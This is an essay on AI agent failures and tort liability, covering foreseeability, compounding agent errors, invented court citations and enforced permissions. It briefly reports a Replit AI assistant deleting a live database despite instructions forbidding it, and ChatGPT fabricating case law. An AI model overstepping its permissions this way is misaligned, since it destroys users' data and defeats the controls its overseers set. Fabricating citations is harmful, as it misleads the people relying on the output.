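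Tools can make an input that is unfamiliar to a model manageable for the agent built on it. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let agents write files and run code in four of the rare languages. GPT-5.4, which had solved at most 11.2% of the problems in any of these languages in the earlier study, now solved 99.7%. In Brainfuck it often wrote a Python program that produced the Brainfuck code, so most of its work was in a familiar language. When the researchers forbade this, the number of Brainfuck problems it solved fell from 79 of 80 to 29. A company that removes a tool can therefore make a task hard again, so the expert should test the whole system as the customer used it.

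The last candidate is the set of conditions in which the developer tested the system, including the requests, tools, task length and scoring. *From Approximation to Emergence* counts the scoring rule as part of the distribution for language models, since developers may tune a model to whatever scores well on the test. This definition shows whether the developer had checked the system under similar conditions, though not whether the model had seen anything similar. Whether the developer had checked is closer to what a court wants to know, and the developer should have the records.

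Developers choose their own tests, however, so if a company tested very little, almost any failure could fall outside the tested conditions. Such a failure may still be foreseeable. Conditions also change after testing. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that companies move their databases, change data formats and update the tools that agents use. A developer can expect such changes without knowing which will come first.

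### How an agent gets itself into unfamiliar situations

A chatbot answering a single question receives whatever the user typed. An agent also receives the results of its own earlier actions. If it opens the wrong file, it bases its next steps on that file. The mistake also stays in its context, which is the text the model reads before each action. A small error can therefore lead to situations the developer never tested.

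Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong in ordinary situations, but 10% once it has made its first mistake. A developer who tests single steps in ordinary situations would expect one mistake in a 100-step task, but the agent would make more than four on average. The developer could discover this by letting the test run to the end, which is also how one could discover that the game-playing agent went on collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters.

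A failed action in an agent's history can lower its success rate even if the action changed nothing else. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) studied a small open model, Qwen3-8B, in a text-based simulation of household chores. The model completed 40.1% of the chores in runs without invalid actions, but only 6.7% when failed actions and their error messages filled at least 40% of its history. Harder chores cause more errors, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the recorded failures caused the drop. The team therefore paused the model partway through, inserted one to three failed actions that left the house unchanged, and let it continue with the same number of moves. Its success rate fell by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Inserting neutral text of the same length also lowered the success rate, but by 1.9 to 3.8 points less than the failed actions did.

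That is a modest effect, measured in one small model and one simulation. GPT-5.1 also did much worse in runs with errors, completing 33.3% of its chores compared with 80.5% in runs without them, but the team did not run the controlled test on it.

Developers can reduce this problem. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models kept going for longer when they could see only their most recent steps. Telling them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. Hiding the history suits only tasks in which the early steps don't matter later. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead saves copies of the agent's context and working environment, so that the agent can go back to a point before the error.

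Recovering from an error helps an agent mainly with similar errors. According to *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of those of a different type. A developer who has seen an agent recover from many missing-file errors should therefore not assume that it will recover from a wrong password.

### Deriving errors from the training goal

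McCoy and his co-authors set out to predict the errors of language models from the way developers train them. Their argument starts from a rule of probability:

P(answer given request) is proportional to P(request given answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the request, and the second measures how likely the answer is as a piece of text. If a task has only one right answer and the model estimates the fit perfectly, the second factor makes no difference. But the model's estimate is never perfect, so it can produce a likely-sounding wrong answer instead of an unlikely right one. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would do worse when the task is rare or the right answer is unlikely text. They expected unlikely inputs to reduce performance too, but by less.

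They found strong evidence for this in tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks. GPT-4 correctly reversed a list of words 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence, and 53% of the time when it was a jumble. In one example, it counted 30 letters correctly but also answered "30" when there were 29. The number 30 is much more common in text than 29. The researchers claimed only that some tasks are harder for these models than others, not that the models can't do them. Developers who read this work in 2023 could foresee this kind of failure.

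Some of these weaknesses have shrunk. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests on OpenAI's o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* and found that the gap between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared, though it came back when they made the tasks harder. Unlikely answers still lowered o1's accuracy, which on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. In *CreativityBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find new uses for objects, models still handled fairly common uses much better than rare ones.

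The best models of late 2026 rarely fail on simple text puzzles. GPT-6.2 Astra answered every question correctly in 98.3% of the groups of mathematical and symbolic questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. When a model answers the familiar version of an altered question, the mistake looks like a remnant of the old effect. But 73% of the wrong answers in the study came from misreading images, which a theory about predicting words gave no particular reason to expect. A developer still working from the 2023 list would therefore be testing for the wrong things.

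### Right 97% of the time

Kelly and colleagues arranged their 544 questions in 136 groups of four closely related questions and asked each model every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

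If each of those 16 answers had an independent 97% chance of being right, models would get only 61% of the groups completely right. They do better because a model that answers a question correctly once usually does so again. However, a model's success on one question only weakly predicts its success on the others in the group. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got 80.5% of the groups completely right, and would have got 77.4% if its success on each question had been unrelated to its success on the others. When one of the 12 best models made an error in a group, it usually did so on only one of the four questions.

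A developer can therefore predict that its model will sometimes miscount objects or misjudge a position in a picture. These two mistakes account for more than half of the wrong answers. But the developer can't tell which picture will cause errors by testing a similar one. Other companies' models can be a better guide. In one group of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, which produced 78 errors in 108 tries. The other three questions together produced 11. After an incident, an investigator could give the same input to several rival models. If most of them fail too, the cause is probably a weakness that the whole industry could have looked for.

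The researchers chose questions that earlier models had answered incorrectly, so these error rates do not apply to everyday use. Error rates also depend on a model's settings. Making Gemini 4 Carbon reason less before answering cut its consistent success on mathematical and symbolic questions from 97.5% to 55.1%, but barely affected its score on images. A company that reduces reasoning to save money should test the model again.

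Rabanser, Kapoor and their co-authors found a similar problem in agents that did web research and customer service. Across 15 models released over 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. The agents usually coped with technical faults, such as a tool that failed to respond, but many were sensitive to rewording. A customer who asks to "end my plan" may get a different result from one who asks to "cancel my subscription". The newest models in the study came out in mid-2026, so newer ones may do better.

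Cautious behavior can also depend on the setting. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) measured how often four models inspected safety evidence before acting, across five fields including healthcare and content moderation. Each model's rate varied by 10 to 16 percentage points between fields. Three of the four were most careful in healthcare, so a hospital's test could overstate how careful a model would be elsewhere. The most and least careful models were the same in every field, however, so testing in one field helped predict how the models would compare in another.

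### Four parties and a stove

Abungu imagines an agent that runs in the cloud and controls a home's appliances. It turns on the electric stove while the resident is asleep, something nearby catches fire, and the resident is burned. This case is easy under the general-type-of-harm rule, since everyone knows that an unattended stove can burn people. It is harder to decide who should have prevented the fire if different companies trained the model, built the agent and made the stove.

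| Party | What it controls | What it could have foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, general tests, terms of use | The model will sometimes misread a request or build on its own mistakes |
| Agent company | Instructions, tools and the limits on each tool | Such a mistake could turn on a stove |
| Stove maker | Whether the stove accepts remote commands | A command may arrive when nobody is in the kitchen |
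| Resident | Which appliances to connect, what to ask for | Little beyond what the companies explained |

The model developer knows most about the model's errors but may never have heard of the stove, while the agent company knows about the stove but can't see the training data. Each can truthfully say that it lacked information the other had. Neither needed that information, though, because the stove could have required someone to press a button on it before heating up, which would have worked whatever error the model made.

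Courts can divide responsibility among several companies, and the EU's new product liability directive lets an injured person claim compensation from the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product. The injured person must still find out which company's part failed, and the agent's logs may be spread across all the companies.

The step on precautions is harder to apply, because a general-purpose model has no natural operational design domain. Its developer may forbid some uses but invites customers to think of others. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a lease or plan a diet isn't misusing it. The developer therefore can't treat every use it didn't foresee as the customer's mistake, but customers can't expect every use to have been tested.

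Agents often work with money and data, and US courts frequently refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. A business whose agent deletes its records may therefore have to rely on its contract with the supplier, which often limits what the supplier has to pay.

### Declared uses, tested tasks and permissions

A developer without a design domain can still set limits by listing the tasks its product is meant for. This works well for a specialized product, such as a tool that drafts contracts, because a customer can see whether a task is on the list. For a general assistant, the list would be either endless or too vague to help, and advertising that promises help with everything would contradict it.

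The developer can also publish the tasks it has tested and how consistently the system performed them. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into regular use, with higher minimums for agents that work without supervision. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, but an unacceptable replacement for that person. Models often fail on one question and succeed on very similar ones, so the tests should include several versions of each task.

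Permissions limit what an agent can do, whatever input it receives. Suppose a bookkeeping agent can read every invoice but can only pay known suppliers, up to $500 at a time and 20 times a day. Nobody can list all the strange invoices it might receive, but the company knows that the agent can't pay out more than $10,000 in a day. A robotaxi company can't rule out injuries this way, because any car that can move can hit someone.

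A permission is only reliable if software enforces it. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A model has to interpret an instruction just as it does any other text, so it can get the instruction wrong in the same ways. If the assistant's account had lacked the right to delete the database, the deletion would have been blocked however the model interpreted the instruction.

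Limiting an agent's permissions does not prevent every harm. An agent that may read private files and send emails can leak the files, even though each permission looks harmless alone. A person asked to approve every action may stop checking carefully, just as people ignore an alarm that goes off too often. Backups can restore a deleted database but can't undo an email that someone has already read. Even a system with no permissions can do damage if people act on what it writes.

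### Invented court cases

The best-known example of such damage is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The judge sanctioned the lawyers, who had vouched for the decisions even after the court questioned them. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that such inventions are a "foreseeable engineering risk" rather than a random glitch.

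Part of their argument is a mathematical model, which they describe as a deliberate simplification. It represents four types of content as short lists of numbers. The types are neutral facts, sound legal analysis, an unsettled legal question and fabrication. At every step, the model adds the type that best matches a weighted average of everything so far. Given a request based on *Mata*, it restates facts twice, produces six steps of sound analysis and then switches to fabrication. The researchers attribute the switch to the unsettled question.

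Their own numbers don't support that explanation. Without the unsettled question, the same calculation gives an earlier switch, after two steps of sound analysis. The numbers for fabrication point in a similar direction to those for sound analysis but are larger, so a long enough run of sound analysis will always lead to fabrication. This result follows from the numbers they chose, so we can learn little from it about real models.

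Their legal conclusion has better support elsewhere. Restrepo and colleagues list similar incidents in Australia and Canada and a Colorado case with nearly 30 defective citations. In 2024 the American Bar Association told lawyers to understand what these tools can get wrong. The theory of likely text suggests that this happens because a made-up citation in the right format can be a more likely continuation than an admission that no such case exists. Any lawyer can now predict that ChatGPT may invent a case, even though none could have predicted that it would invent one called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Looking up every citation would expose an invented case. Checking only the first few would not be enough, since a long run of correct citations doesn't guarantee that the next one is correct.

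Lawyers are responsible for what they sign, so most of the consequences have so far fallen on them. Courts have not settled whether the companies that make the tools are liable too. A company that sells a legal research tool could have it look up each citation in a database of real cases before showing it to the lawyer, and would find it hard to justify not doing so. The lookup would not catch real cases that the tool misdescribes. The maker of a general chatbot has a better defense if it warns users clearly, but it also knows that lawyers use its product.

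### Whether a missing boundary is an excuse or a fault

Some researchers would conclude that a product without limits on its use has more failures that nobody could foresee. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* treats unforeseeable errors as a characteristic of AI. Wang, Liu and their co-authors likewise argue that when a system's uses are open-ended, nobody can list in advance all the ways they may differ from its training.

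Abungu argues that developers should not benefit from unpredictability they chose. By this argument, releasing a product without boundaries is itself the foreseeable risk.

The first conclusion is right about particular failures and probably about some kinds of failure too. But a company that can't list the situations its agent will meet knows this when it decides what the agent may do. It can keep the agent away from a stove, for example, without foreseeing a strange request.

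The second conclusion goes too far if it means that selling a general-purpose model is careless in itself. Personal computers and search engines also come without a list of approved uses. "The model may fail at something" is too broad to prove carelessness, just as "the car hits someone" is.

The second conclusion is convincing when the injured person can name the missing limit, such as a button on the stove, an account that can't delete the database, or a check of each citation. Proving that the model's error was bizarre then does little to help the developer. The first conclusion is stronger when a chatbot gives a wrong answer to a question that nobody had reason to test, and any practical limit that would have stopped it would also have blocked thousands of useful answers.

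Judges may well disagree about the cases in between. If they accepted the lack of boundaries as an excuse in those cases, a company could improve its legal position by testing fewer tasks and giving its agents more permissions.
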